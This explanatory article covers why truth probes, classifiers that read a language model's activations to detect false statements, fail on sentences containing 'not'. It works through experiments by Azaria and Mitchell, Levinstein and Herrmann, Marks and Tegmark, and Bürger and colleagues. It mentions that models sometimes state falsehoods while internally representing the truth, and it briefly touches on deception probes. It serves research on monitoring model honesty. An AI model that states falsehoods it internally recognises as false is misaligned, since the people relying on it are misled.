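# Why truth probes for language models fail on negated statements

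## What is a truth probe, and what should it do with the word "not"?

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a large language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a sentence, to predict whether the sentence is true. Language models sometimes produce falsehoods even though their activations contain enough information to identify them as false, so a probe could serve as a lie detector. Early probes separated true from false statements with high accuracy, but many failed on sentences containing "not". A probe trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" may do no better than chance on sentences like "Paris is not in France". Some do far worse than chance, scoring true negations as false and false ones as true.

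Most of the early experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models, mainly from the LLaMA family, that newer ones have since replaced. The problem persists in at least some later models. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested the base versions (before any chat training) of two open models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, and found that probes trained on simple statements still separated true negated statements from false ones in reverse, scoring the false ones higher.

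### From a sentence to a vector

The models in question are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each one into a vector, a list of d numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model). The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 32 in that model. Each layer contains an attention step, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a small neural network that works on every vector separately. A layer does not overwrite the vectors it receives. It adds its result on top:

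x_l = x_(l−1) + (what layer l computes from x_(l−1))

Engineers call this running sum the residual stream. From here on, "activation" means the value of the residual stream at one layer for one token. Most work on truth probes uses these activations, including *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024).

"The city of Paris is in France." is about eight tokens long, so a 32-layer model produces about 250 activations for it, and a probe normally reads just one. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation over "Paris" cannot depend on "France", and only the last token can draw on the whole sentence. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for reading the last token, which is usually the full stop.

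Experiments also support this choice. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt with two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and measured how strongly the model favoured TRUE over FALSE. They then reran the prompt once for each token and layer, each time replacing that single activation with the matching one from a run that had "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Three groups of activations could push the answer towards TRUE: those over the city's name, those at the very end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, and those over the statement's last word and full stop. Marks and Tegmark took this last group to hold the model's representation of whether the statement is true.

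LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model in the study, showed the pattern for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish vocabulary. The results also depend on whether the activations come from the full stop or the word before it. At that last word, Marks and Tegmark sometimes saw activations group by the word itself, so sentences ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

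### Linear probes

A linear probe reduces an activation a to one number:

score(a) = w · a + b

The vector w has the same number of entries as a, and b is a constant. The product w · a measures how far the activation lies along the direction of w, which is why researchers call this direction a "truth direction". The probe labels a statement true when its score is above zero, so b sets the cut-off. Methods differ mainly in how they choose w.

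Logistic regression converts the score into a probability and searches for the w that gives the correct labels the highest probability. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, write it like this:

P(true | a) = σ(w · (a − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and μ is the mean activation over the training set. Subtracting μ serves the same purpose as b because it sets the cut-off at the training average. The probe can therefore misclassify a new kind of sentence whose average activation is different.

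The mass-mean probe, which Marks and Tegmark proposed, needs no search at all. Its direction runs from the mean activation of the false statements, μ₋, to the mean activation of the true ones, μ₊:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

The probability is again σ(w · a), with a centred. Their complaint about logistic regression was that it looks for the boundary that best separates the two classes, and if some unrelated feature overlaps with truth, the best boundary tilts away from that feature. The resulting w classifies well but no longer points along truth. Mass-mean probing keeps the direction and, when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, corrects the boundary separately:

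P(true | a) = σ(w · Σ⁻¹a)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their class means. Marks and Tegmark proved that this corrected probe is the same as logistic regression, up to scale, when the classes are Gaussian with equal covariance. They used the version without Σ on unfamiliar datasets.

A probe has thousands of adjustable numbers, so it could find a direction that separates true from false statements even if the model had learned nothing about truth. To test this, Bao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B random weights and trained four kinds of probe on its activations for statements about animals. On held-out statements, these probes scored at or slightly above chance, while all four were perfect when the model had its real weights. The signal therefore comes from the trained model, but the test doesn't show that the signal is truth. The difference μ₊ − μ₋ contains every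 feature that differs on average between the true and false sentences in the training set, and these may include features other than truth.

### Four statements and three labels

Four sentences show why this matters for negation. Each has a truth value τ, which is +1 if the whole sentence is true and −1 if it is false, and a polarity p, which is +1 if the sentence is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The core proposition is the sentence without any "not", and its truth value is the product τp.

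| Statement | Truth value τ | Polarity p | Core proposition τp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Any two of the labels τ, p and τp determine the third. Both τ and p are plus or minus one, so each squares to one. Multiplying τp by p therefore gives τ, and multiplying it by τ gives p. But if the four kinds of sentence are equally common, no single label predicts another.

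In the top two rows, the affirmative sentences, p is always +1, so τ and τp are equal. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences therefore gets the same labels whether its designer meant it to learn the truth of the sentence or of the core proposition. On negated sentences the two labels are opposites.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, describes the same ambiguity in deception probes. In that study's game, a model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and report its opposite to a rival. On ally trials, "the true bit" and "the answer the model should give" are always the same label, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. Fitting a probe to either label gives the same result, so the ally data cannot show which one the probe measures. But for negation as for deception, identical labels do not show that the model holds two separate features, or predict which reading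 will fit a given probe on new data. Those questions require experiments. For example, Bürger and colleagues' experiments led them to posit two directions in activation space, one for truth in general and one whose sign depends on polarity.

A little algebra shows what a linear probe needs from the model. Suppose the activations held only polarity and the core proposition, each along its own direction. The best a linear probe could do is

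score = αp + β(τp) + b

The probe scores "Paris is in France" above "Paris is in Japan" only if β is positive, and "Paris is not in Japan" above "Paris is not in France" only if β is negative, so no choice of α, β and b ranks both pairs correctly. If a linear probe ranks all four sentences correctly, the model must already have combined the "not" with the fact and stored the result along another direction.

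Inserting "not" into a statement reverses its truth label, so it should also reverse a probe's verdict. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) gives a reason beyond accuracy. It lists coherence among the requirements for treating something inside a model as a belief, meaning that the representation should satisfy the consistency conditions that apply to beliefs. For a sentence and its negation, the natural condition is that their probabilities sum to one. A probe that ignores "not" and scores only the core proposition badly violates this condition, since it scores both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. A coherent probe can still be inaccurate. For example, a probe that accepts "Paris is in Japan" and rejects "Paris is not in Japan" is perfectly coherent but wrong about both. The paper also treats coherence as a matter of degree, as it is in people.

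### Flip, collapse and threshold shift

Studies of truth probes report accuracy and AUROC. Accuracy is the share of statements that fall on the correct side of the cut-off. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as one half. An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance, and 0 means a perfectly reversed ranking. Swapping the true and false labels reverses the correct order of every pair, so the new AUROC is one minus the original. A probe with an AUROC of 0.03 for the truth of negated statements therefore has an AUROC of 0.97 for the truth of their core propositions.

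The scores below are invented. All four probes handle the affirmative sentences equally well, and the cut-off is zero throughout.

| | Working probe | Flip | Collapse | Threshold shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −2 | +2 | +0.5 | +3 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | +2 | −2 | +0.5 | +5 |
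| Accuracy, negated only | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| AUROC, negated only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AUROC, all four | 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.75 |

In a flip, the probe scores false negated statements above true ones. Anyone who knows that a statement is negated can correct the probe's verdict by reversing it. Poulis and colleagues found nearly complete flips, with AUROC near 0, in some early layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In a collapse, the probe cannot tell true negations from false ones, and changing the sign or cut-off does not help. If there are only two sentences, they get the same score; in a real dataset, the scores of true and false negations overlap.

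Threshold shift is easier to miss than collapse. The probe ranks the negated sentences correctly, but the word "not" raises both scores above zero, so the probe labels both true. AUROC is still a perfect 1 because it depends only on how the negated sentences rank against each other. Accuracy is 50%, as it is in a collapse, so you need both numbers to tell the two failures apart. A cut-off of +4 would fix the labels on the negated sentences but make the probe mislabel affirmative ones. Bürger and colleagues describe a mismatch of this kind, noting that affirmative and negated sentences need slightly different cut-offs.

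They also found a shift of this kind between topics. Their own classifier, with a cut-off learned from other subjects, mislabelled about 200 statements on the locations of cities, all of them false. The AUROC for that dataset was still 1.0, which means the classifier ranked the true statements above the false ones and the errors came from a misplaced cut-off.

The bottom row of the table shows why pooling affirmative and negated sentences can mislead. A complete flip scores 0.5 on the pooled set, as if the probe had no information about truth, while a collapse scores a respectable 0.875. Results on negation are hard to interpret unless a study reports them separately for each polarity.

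### The paired datasets

Most of the evidence comes from a few sets of template sentences that Marks and Tegmark built. The best known, cities, uses the template "The city of [city] is in [country]." They took cities of more than 500,000 people from a public database and dropped city-states and any cities that shared a name. Each remaining city appears in one true and one false sentence. They drew the wrong country at random, weighting each country by how often it appears in the true sentences. Without that weighting, sentences ending in "China" would have been more likely to be true than false, because China has many large cities.

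Its negated counterpart, neg_cities, uses "The city of [city] is not in [country]." and reverses the labels. Each sentence therefore has a match in the other set that requires the same knowledge and differs by one word. Bürger and colleagues count 1,496 statements in cities. Poulis and colleagues, who take the set from the same source, count 1,594 in each of cities and neg_cities, so the two studies may not use exactly the same sentences.

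The other common pair covers vocabulary. In sp_en_trans the template is "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'." and half the words have a random wrong translation. Marks, who speaks Spanish, deleted ambiguous cases by hand. The negated version, neg_sp_en_trans, replaces "means" with "does not mean". Each set has 354 statements. Bürger and colleagues added four topics in affirmative and negated form: chemical symbols (186 statements), animal classes (164), the home countries of inventors (406) and assorted scientific facts (561). They made the negated versions by inserting "not", following Levinstein and Herrmann, who had reported the failure on negation in 2023.

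Adding "not" to a statement flips its truth label, but it also changes how truth relates to probability. Marks and Tegmark measured how the truth of a statement correlates with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to its text. The correlation was strongly positive for the affirmative sets, 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for sp_en_trans, but −0.63 and −0.89 for their negated versions. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is still France. A statement therefore tends to be more probable when the claim it makes or negates is true, so a probe trained on affirmative sentences could just as easily be detecting likelihood as truth.

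## What happens when a probe trained on affirmative statements meets negated ones?

The failure became known through a classifier described in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023). The classifier was trained almost entirely on affirmative sentences and did well on topics outside its training data. Within a few months, two other researchers rebuilt it and tested it on sentences containing "not". It did worse than chance in most of their tests.

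### Azaria and Mitchell's classifier

The dataset has 6,084 statements, about half of them true, on cities (1,458), inventions (876), chemical elements (930), animals (1,008), companies (1,200) and scientific facts (612). For the first five topics, Azaria and Mitchell turned entries from a table of properties into true sentences such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1". They made false sentences by swapping in the value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). For scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each one. They then removed 48 facts that at least one of two human checkers had questioned.

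The classifier is a small neural network that takes the activation over the last word of a statement, at one layer, and returns a number between 0 and 1. Azaria and Mitchell tried five layers in each of two open 32-layer models, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA-2-7B. The 4,096 numbers of the activation feed 256 units, which feed 128, then 64, then a single output. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum and replaces it with zero if it is negative, so the network can bend its boundary between true and false, which a linear probe can't do. The network has about 1.1 million adjustable numbers and was trained on roughly 5,000 statements.

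The classifier has so many parameters that it might have memorised its training set. To check, Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the true and false labels at random and retrained it. Its accuracy on the training data was then only 62.5%, against 86.4% with the real labels, so the real labels must follow some pattern in the activations.

Each classifier was tested on a topic left out of its training, so learning which countries turn up in true sentences about cities would not help it with chemical elements. At OPT-6.7b's best layer, the 20th, accuracy averaged 71% over the six topics, from 61% on animals to 81% on cities. For LLaMA-2-7B, it averaged 83% at layer 16 and reached 92% on cities. When OPT-6.7b was given a few labelled examples and asked directly whether a statement was true, its accuracy was about 54%.

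Testing on a held-out topic changes the subject matter but leaves the grammar much the same. Bürger and colleagues describe the training set as affirmative only. Azaria and Mitchell scored a few extra sentences by hand, including two negated ones. "Humans don't need water" got 0.03 and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress" got 0.08. These low scores are correct because both sentences are false, but the list has no true negated sentence, so a classifier that gave every negated sentence a low score would have done just as well on these two.

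### The test on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 33 billion parameters and 60 layers. They kept the network's design but added a seventh dataset, Capitals, whose 10,000 statements overlap heavily with Cities. They used only layers 52, 56 and 60. For each dataset and layer, they trained ten classifiers and kept the most accurate, whereas Azaria and Mitchell had averaged three. They took the activation at the word before the full stop, after finding in early trials that the full stop itself worked about as well.

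The replicated probe worked on affirmative statements. On topics left out of training, its accuracy ranged from about 70–79% for chemical elements to 97% for capitals, where overlap with Cities helped.

NegFacts and NegCompanies are datasets made by inserting a negation into some of the sentences in Scientific Facts and Companies, respectively. For example, "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". NegCompanies has 550 statements, and about half of the statements in each negated dataset are true.

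The classifiers were trained in two rounds. The first used only affirmative datasets, excluding the test topic. The second used all seven affirmative datasets plus the negated statements from the other topic, so a classifier tested on NegFacts had trained on NegCompanies, and vice versa.

| Layer | Facts | NegFacts, round 1 | NegFacts, round 2 | Companies | NegCompanies, round 1 | NegCompanies, round 2 |
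|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (last) | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% | 74.2% | 43.1% | 59.6% |

Five of the six accuracies from round 1 are below 50%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original classifiers had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training sets but not outside them, rather than a representation of truth.

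A little arithmetic gives more detail about round 1. When half the statements are true,

accuracy = ½ × (share of true statements labelled true + 1 − share of false statements labelled true)

On a balanced set, an accuracy of 37.3% means that the classifier labelled false negations true about 25 percentage points more often than it did true negations. A shifted threshold alone can't explain this, because if every true negation scored above every false one, accuracy would be at least 50% at any threshold. The classifier must therefore score some false negations above some true ones.

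The flip was only partial. A classifier that ignored "not" but was otherwise as accurate as on affirmative facts would have scored about 18% on NegFacts. At layers 56 and 52, the actual score was roughly 40% of the way from chance to 18%.

The results for companies are harder to interpret. With 550 statements, guessing scores within about four points of 50% about 95% of the time, so 46.0% is hardly distinguishable from chance, while 55.5% is a little better. This looks more like a collapse to near chance, with a slight reversal at layer 52.

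### What the design leaves open

The round 1 result is fairly solid. The round 2 result, which Levinstein and Herrmann found "surprisingly poor", is weaker evidence because several features of the experiment could have lowered the accuracy.

The seven affirmative datasets hold about 16,000 statements, so the 550 from NegCompanies made up only about 3% of the training set. Adding them still raised accuracy on NegFacts by 12 points at the last layer and by 23 at layer 52. This makes it hard to tell whether the classifiers could not learn to handle negation or just had too few examples. Levinstein and Herrmann expected that more negated examples would probably produce better probes, and later work on training with both polarities, covered in a section below, suggests they were right.

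Round 2 may also have handicapped the classifier by putting the affirmative version of every test sentence into the training set, which Levinstein and Herrmann counted as extra help. A classifier that has learned to label "The earth orbits the sun" true may label "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" true as well, because the two sentences have very similar activations.

Levinstein and Herrmann report only accuracy, not AUROC, so their table doesn't show how much of the accuracy lost in round 2 came from a misplaced cut-off and how much from a failure to separate true statements from false ones. Azaria and Mitchell had earlier found that moving the cut-off could recover some accuracy. They tested their classifier on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written and three people had fact-checked. At the last layer, accuracy was 62% but AUROC was 0.76, and the classifiers labelled about 70% of the sentences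 true. When they used 30% of the sentences to choose a new cut-off, which averaged 0.87 instead of 0.5, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%.

Levinstein and Herrmann's choice of layers may also have hurt their results, since all three lie in the final seventh of the model. In LLaMA-2-7B, the average accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's probes fell steadily from 83% at layer 16 to 71% at the last layer, which they noted is mainly used to produce the next word. Later layer-by-layer measurements show that a probe's behaviour on negations changes a good deal with depth.

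Because the classifier is a neural network, it has no single direction to compare with a truth direction. This also makes round 2 puzzling, because a network with hidden layers, unlike a linear probe, can learn to combine polarity and the core proposition into the truth of the sentence. If LLaMA 30b represented both at these layers, the classifier could in principle have learned to do this, given enough examples. Its failure is another reason to suspect that there were too few negated statements, though five passes through the training data may also have been too few.

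Finally, the model might not have understood the negations. *This is not a Dataset* (García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues, 2023) introduced about 400,000 true and false sentences of common knowledge, about two thirds of them containing negation, and described the language models of the time as failing to interpret it. If LLaMA 30b did not process the negation in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", no probe could have read from the activations that the sentence is false. The probing experiment did not check for this, for example by asking the model about the same sentences. But a failure to understand negation would by itself lead to guessing, and the results on NegFacts are well below chance, so the classifiers were picking up a signal that tended to give the wrong answer.

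### A feature that changes sides

Marks and Tegmark suggested that a probe trained on affirmative statements might detect something that correlates with truth in those statements, such as a "close association" between two names. They suspected that medium-sized models, or the middle layers of larger ones, represent ideas like this, which are more abstract than surface wording but less abstract than truth. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, while "Beijing" and "Poland" are not. In affirmative sentences about cities, a close association between the two names means that the sentence is true. "The city of Beijing is not in China" contains the same closely associated names, but it is false.

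Marks and Tegmark consider two datasets, such as cities and neg_cities, and two features that the model represents along different directions. One feature, f⁺, correlates with truth in both datasets. The other, f⁻, correlates with truth in the first and with falsehood in the second. The layout of the plotted activations depends on how much each feature varies. If f⁺ varies more, true statements from both datasets lie on the same side. If f⁻ varies more, they lie on opposite sides. If both vary a lot, the direction separating true from false statements in one dataset is nearly perpendicular to the direction in the other. Marks and Tegmark found this perpendicular pattern for cities and neg_cities at layer 12 of LLaMA-2-13B.

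The same idea predicts how a probe will do. Let u and v be perpendicular directions of length one, with u for truth and v for association. Let a be the average distance between true and false affirmative statements along u, and b the distance along v. On average, the step from false to true is then

affirmative statements: a·u + b·v
negated statements: a·u − b·v

A mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements uses the first of these as its direction w. For negated statements, the gap between its average score for true ones and its average score for false ones is

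w · (a·u − b·v) = a² − b²

The gap is a² + b² on affirmative statements and a² − b² on negated ones. If the association feature is stronger than the truth feature (b greater than a), the probe flips. If they are equally strong, the gap is zero and the probe collapses. If truth is stronger, the probe still ranks negated statements correctly on average, but by a smaller margin. The intermediate result on NegFacts would fit a probe in which association is stronger than truth but truth still has some effect. This is only a guide, since Levinstein and Herrmann's probes were not linear.

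The hypothesis explains the direction of the error, which overfitting does not. It also gives a reason to train on affirmative and negated statements together, because their b·v terms have opposite signs and should cancel.

"Close association" may be too narrow a name, though. Marks and Tegmark also used sentences such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their counterparts with "smaller". In LLaMA-2-13B, true statements separated from false ones in opposite directions in the two sets, as can happen with sentences and their negations. Neither set contains "not", and sixty-one has no special association with seventy-four. A feature for whether the first number is larger would produce this pattern. The feature whose correlation with truth reverses may therefore differ between datasets, and adding "not" is one of several ways to expose it.

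### Is the feature just how likely the text is?

Two closely associated names also make a likely sentence, so the association feature might just be the probability of the text. The right-hand column below shows the AUROC that log probability alone would get as a truth detector, calculated from each of Marks and Tegmark's correlations between truth and log probability. These figures are rough because the conversion assumes that half the statements are true and that log probabilities are normally distributed with the same spread for true and false statements.

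| Dataset | Correlation of truth with log probability | Approximate AUROC of log probability alone |
|---|---|---|
| cities | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| sp_en_trans | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| neg_cities | −0.63 | 0.13 |
| neg_sp_en_trans | −0.89 | 0.00 |

A classifier that used only each sentence's probability, not the model's activations, would label almost all the affirmative statements correctly and almost all the negated ones incorrectly.

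Azaria and Mitchell, by contrast, found sentence probability to be a poor guide to truth. OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" a probability thousands of times higher than "The world is round and rotates". The two findings are compatible because probability depends heavily on a sentence's length and how common its words are, and Azaria and Mitchell compared sentences that varied in both. The sentences in the cities data all follow the same template, so most of the remaining difference in probability comes from whether the country matches the city.

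Azaria and Mitchell tried to remove the effect of length and wording by comparing a statement's probability after "It is true that" with its probability after "It is false that". This comparison was 56% accurate on average and 69% accurate on companies. Their classifier did much better, so it can't have relied on raw likelihood alone. It could still have relied entirely on a feature for association, because a model may represent how well two names go together without that showing in the probability of the full sentence.

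Marks and Tegmark ran a more direct control. They had LLaMA-13B generate 10,000 pieces of ordinary text, up to 100 tokens long, and ended each one with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These texts are not factual claims, so the two groups differ in probability but not in truth. They trained probes to tell the likely endings from the unlikely ones, then tested the probes on separating true statements from false. The probes were accurate on sp_en_trans, where truth and probability nearly coincide, and worse than chance on datasets where the two are negatively correlated.

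So a probe that detects likelihood does fail in the expected way, and the activations evidently contain information about truth beyond likelihood, since other probes did well where this one failed. But the control doesn't show whether a probe trained only on affirmative statements relies on likelihood. The predictability of a web page's last token may be a different feature, along a different direction, from how well "Paris" goes with "France".

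### Other properties that coincide with truth

Levinstein and Herrmann compared the probe to an image classifier trained to tell cows from camels. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, the classifier may learn to tell grass from sand instead, and then label a cow on a beach a camel.

They thought truth probes were especially prone to this because researchers can train only on statements whose truth is known and undisputed, which rules out "France is hexagonal" or "We are morally responsible for our choices". Among the remaining statements, many properties coincide with truth or nearly do. They list "true and contains no negation", "true and expressed in the style of Wikipedia", "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "accepted by the scientific community", among others. A probe for any of these would have done very well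 on the original datasets. It might even beat a probe for truth if some labels are wrong. Scientific Facts, for instance, includes the claim that humans have five senses, which is widely believed and at least debatable.

How far does the negation result bear this out? Each candidate makes a prediction for NegFacts, assuming that the probe reads it as reliably as the real probes handled affirmative facts:

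| What the probe reads | Verdict on true negations | Verdict on false negations | Expected accuracy on NegFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole statement is true | true | false | about 82% |
| The statement is true and contains no negation | false | false | 50% |
| The statement is commonly believed | true | false | about 82% |
| The core proposition is true, or its terms are closely associated | false | true | about 18% |

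Accuracy in round 1 was 37% to 41%. The property on Levinstein and Herrmann's list that mentions negation doesn't fit these figures, because a probe that tracked it would reject every negated statement and be right half the time. A blend of that property with the core proposition could produce them, as could a blend of truth and association, and the data can't distinguish the two. But any explanation has to include some sensitivity to the core proposition, or to something correlated with it, and no property on the list involves either.

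A probe for common belief would handle negation about as well as a probe for truth, because negating a statement usually reverses whether people believe it. For example, people commonly believe that the earth doesn't orbit the moon, but not that it doesn't orbit the sun. The probes' failure on negated statements is therefore, if anything, evidence that they don't detect common belief. By the same reasoning, a probe that passed every test on negation might still detect common belief rather than truth.

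The part of the argument about labels also applies to some rival properties more than others. Negated sentences are as easy to label as affirmative ones, because the label simply reverses. Researchers can add thousands of them to the training set, which rules out any property whose correlation with truth reverses under negation. It is much harder to find enough statements that are false but widely believed, or true but rarely accepted, and to be sure of their labels. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that better training sets can remove some of the rival properties but doubt that they can remove them all.

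A probe may not need to rule out every other property that fits its training labels, however, if truth is the easiest one to find. In a note to the journal version of *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025), Levinstein and Herrmann allow that probes might naturally find a model's representation of truth if it is "especially perspicuous", and they call this "a highly empirical question". Marks and Tegmark are more optimistic about finding truth, but they acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish it from "commonly believed" or "verifiable" because their statements are simple and uncontroversial.

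## Do models hold truth and polarity in separate directions?

Marks and Tegmark explained the failure on negations with two features, one whose relation to truth stays the same when a sentence is negated and one whose relation reverses. In 2024, Bürger and colleagues expressed a similar structure as an equation and estimated its terms from the activations of six models. Their results suggest that truth and polarity have separate directions, and that a third direction tracks whether the core proposition is true. It is less clear whether the models use these directions in their computations.

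### An equation with two truth terms

The equation approximates the activation a of any statement in dataset i as

a ≈ μ_i + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ_i is the mean activation of the dataset, and τ and p are the truth value and polarity of the statement. The general truth direction, t_G, enters with a plus sign if the whole statement is true and a minus sign if it is false. The polarity-sensitive truth direction, t_P, follows τp, which is the truth value of the core proposition. For the four sentences about Paris, the equation gives:

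| Statement | Approximate activation |
|---|---|
| Paris is in France | μ_A + t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Japan | μ_A − t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in France | μ_N − t_G + t_P |
| Paris is not in Japan | μ_N + t_G − t_P |

The affirmative and negated versions of a topic count as two datasets, so each has its own mean, μ_A and μ_N.

The polarity-sensitive truth direction, t_P, separates sentences by whether their core proposition is true, although its name might suggest that it separates affirmative sentences from negated ones. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" lie on the same side of t_P because their shared core proposition is true. The polarity direction separates affirmative from negated sentences regardless of their truth, and it appears in this equation only implicitly, in the difference μ_A − μ_N. Bürger and colleagues estimate it separately, with logistic regression, for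 the classifier described in a later section.

To find t_G and t_P, they subtract each dataset's mean from its activations, then choose the two vectors that minimise the total squared distance between the activations and their approximations. This is ordinary least squares, so a formula gives the solution directly. They take the same number of statements from every dataset so that large ones such as cities don't dominate.

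If the four kinds of statement are equally common, the formula reduces to averages. Let d_A be the mean activation of true affirmative statements minus that of false ones, and let d_N be the same difference for negated statements. Then

t_G = (d_A + d_N) / 4
t_P = (d_A − d_N) / 4

The general direction is what the two differences have in common, and the polarity-sensitive direction is what they don't.

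A single topic has four group averages, and the equation has four free vectors (μ_A, μ_N, t_G and t_P), so it can match any four averages exactly. Finding a t_G and a t_P for statements about cities would therefore not be evidence for the equation. The equation also claims that the same t_G and t_P work for chemical symbols, animals and inventors, and this could have turned out false.

### When a probe flips, collapses or transfers

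A mass-mean probe trained only on affirmative statements uses the difference between the first two rows of the table, which is 2(t_G + t_P). The factor of two doesn't affect the ranking, so its direction is

t_A = t_G + t_P

For negated statements, the step from false to true is 2(t_G − t_P). The criterion from the previous section therefore applies, with t_G in the place of truth and t_P in the place of association: the probe flips if t_P is longer than t_G, collapses if they are equally long and transfers if t_P is shorter. The earlier calculation assumed perpendicular directions, but the cross terms cancel, so only the lengths matter:

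(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

A two-dimensional example shows this, with t_G = (1, 0) and t_P pointing along the second axis. The table gives each group's average score, with every dataset centred on its own mean.

| Length of t_P | Probe direction t_A | True / false affirmative | True / false negated | AUROC on negated | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | (1, 1.5) | +3.25 / −3.25 | −1.25 / +1.25 | 0.02 | flip |
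| 1 | (1, 1) | +2 / −2 | 0 / 0 | 0.50 | collapse |
| 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | +1.25 / −1.25 | +0.75 / −0.75 | 0.97 | transfer |

The figures in the AUROC column assume that individual statements are normally distributed around their group's average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. With more scatter, all the figures would move towards 0.5, so a probe can have the wrong sign on average and still score an AUROC of 0.4. All three outcomes are calculated from the equation, not measured, so they hold for a real model only as far as the equation does.

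Threshold shift occurs when negation moves all of the probe's scores by the same amount, t_A · (μ_N − μ_A), while the cut-off stays where it was set on affirmative sentences. In this equation, t_P causes flips and collapses, and the polarity direction causes threshold shifts. A single probe can have both kinds of failure.

Logistic regression doesn't use t_A itself. When each class is Gaussian with the same covariance Σ, its direction is proportional to Σ⁻¹t_A, by the equivalence that Marks and Tegmark proved. Putting this into the same calculation gives

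t_Gᵀ Σ⁻¹ t_G − t_Pᵀ Σ⁻¹ t_P

The criterion still compares t_G with t_P, but it now divides each squared length by the variance in that direction. Suppose t_P has length 1.5 and t_G has length 1, as in the first row of the table, but the standard deviation is 0.5 along t_G and 1 along t_P. The expression is then 1/0.25 − 2.25/1 = 1.75. This is positive, so logistic regression would transfer to negated statements, while a mass-mean probe trained on the same sentences would label negated statements the wrong way round.

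This is a rough guide for real probes. An activation has thousands of entries and a training set may have only a few hundred statements, so there are many directions that separate the training data perfectly. The one logistic regression finds depends on fitting details, such as how heavily it penalises large weights.

### The evidence from LLaMA3-8B

Bürger and colleagues did most of their work on the instruction-tuned version of LLaMA3-8B. They read the activation at each statement's last token in layer 12 of 32, where the variance between true and false statements was largest relative to the variance within each class.

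To test whether the directions carry over between topics, they estimated t_G and t_P on five of the six topics and tested them on the sixth, holding out each topic in turn. Along t_G, the AUROC was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along t_P, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as expected if t_P tracks whether the core proposition is true. With all topics and polarities pooled, t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

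The same plots show that a linear classifier trained only on affirmative statements found a direction, t_A, that separated true from false affirmative statements with a small overlap. Along t_A, true and false negated statements were mixed together. By the criterion above, this mixing would be expected if t_G and t_P were of similar length at layer 12.

Their second piece of evidence comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Before applying it, they subtracted each dataset's mean from its activations to remove differences in topic and sentence structure. They then averaged the activations for true and false statements separately, which removed variation unrelated to truth and left two vectors per dataset.

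With affirmative statements only, the first principal component explained about 60% of the remaining variance, and each later one explained far less. With both polarities, the first two components together explained more than 60%. The first had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with t_G, and the second a cosine similarity of 0.97 with t_P. (A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular.)

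Centring makes the two vectors from each dataset equal and opposite, so twelve datasets supply only twelve independent vectors. If each dataset had its own unrelated truth direction, all equally long, any two components would explain about two twelfths of the variance, or 17%. The measured 60% is well above that, which supports the claim that the datasets share two directions, but a third or more of the truth-related variance lies outside the plane they span.

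The same two components explained only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations, so the equation describes group averages well but individual activations poorly. The high AUROC is still possible because most of the variation between two sentences comes from their subject and wording, which a probe can ignore.

To check for truth-related information outside the plane spanned by t_G and t_P, Bürger and colleagues removed that plane from the activations and trained a new direction on what was left. The new direction could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. They concluded that each topic has its own features that correlate with truth. They acknowledge that their analysis shows only that the space of truth directions is at least two-dimensional.

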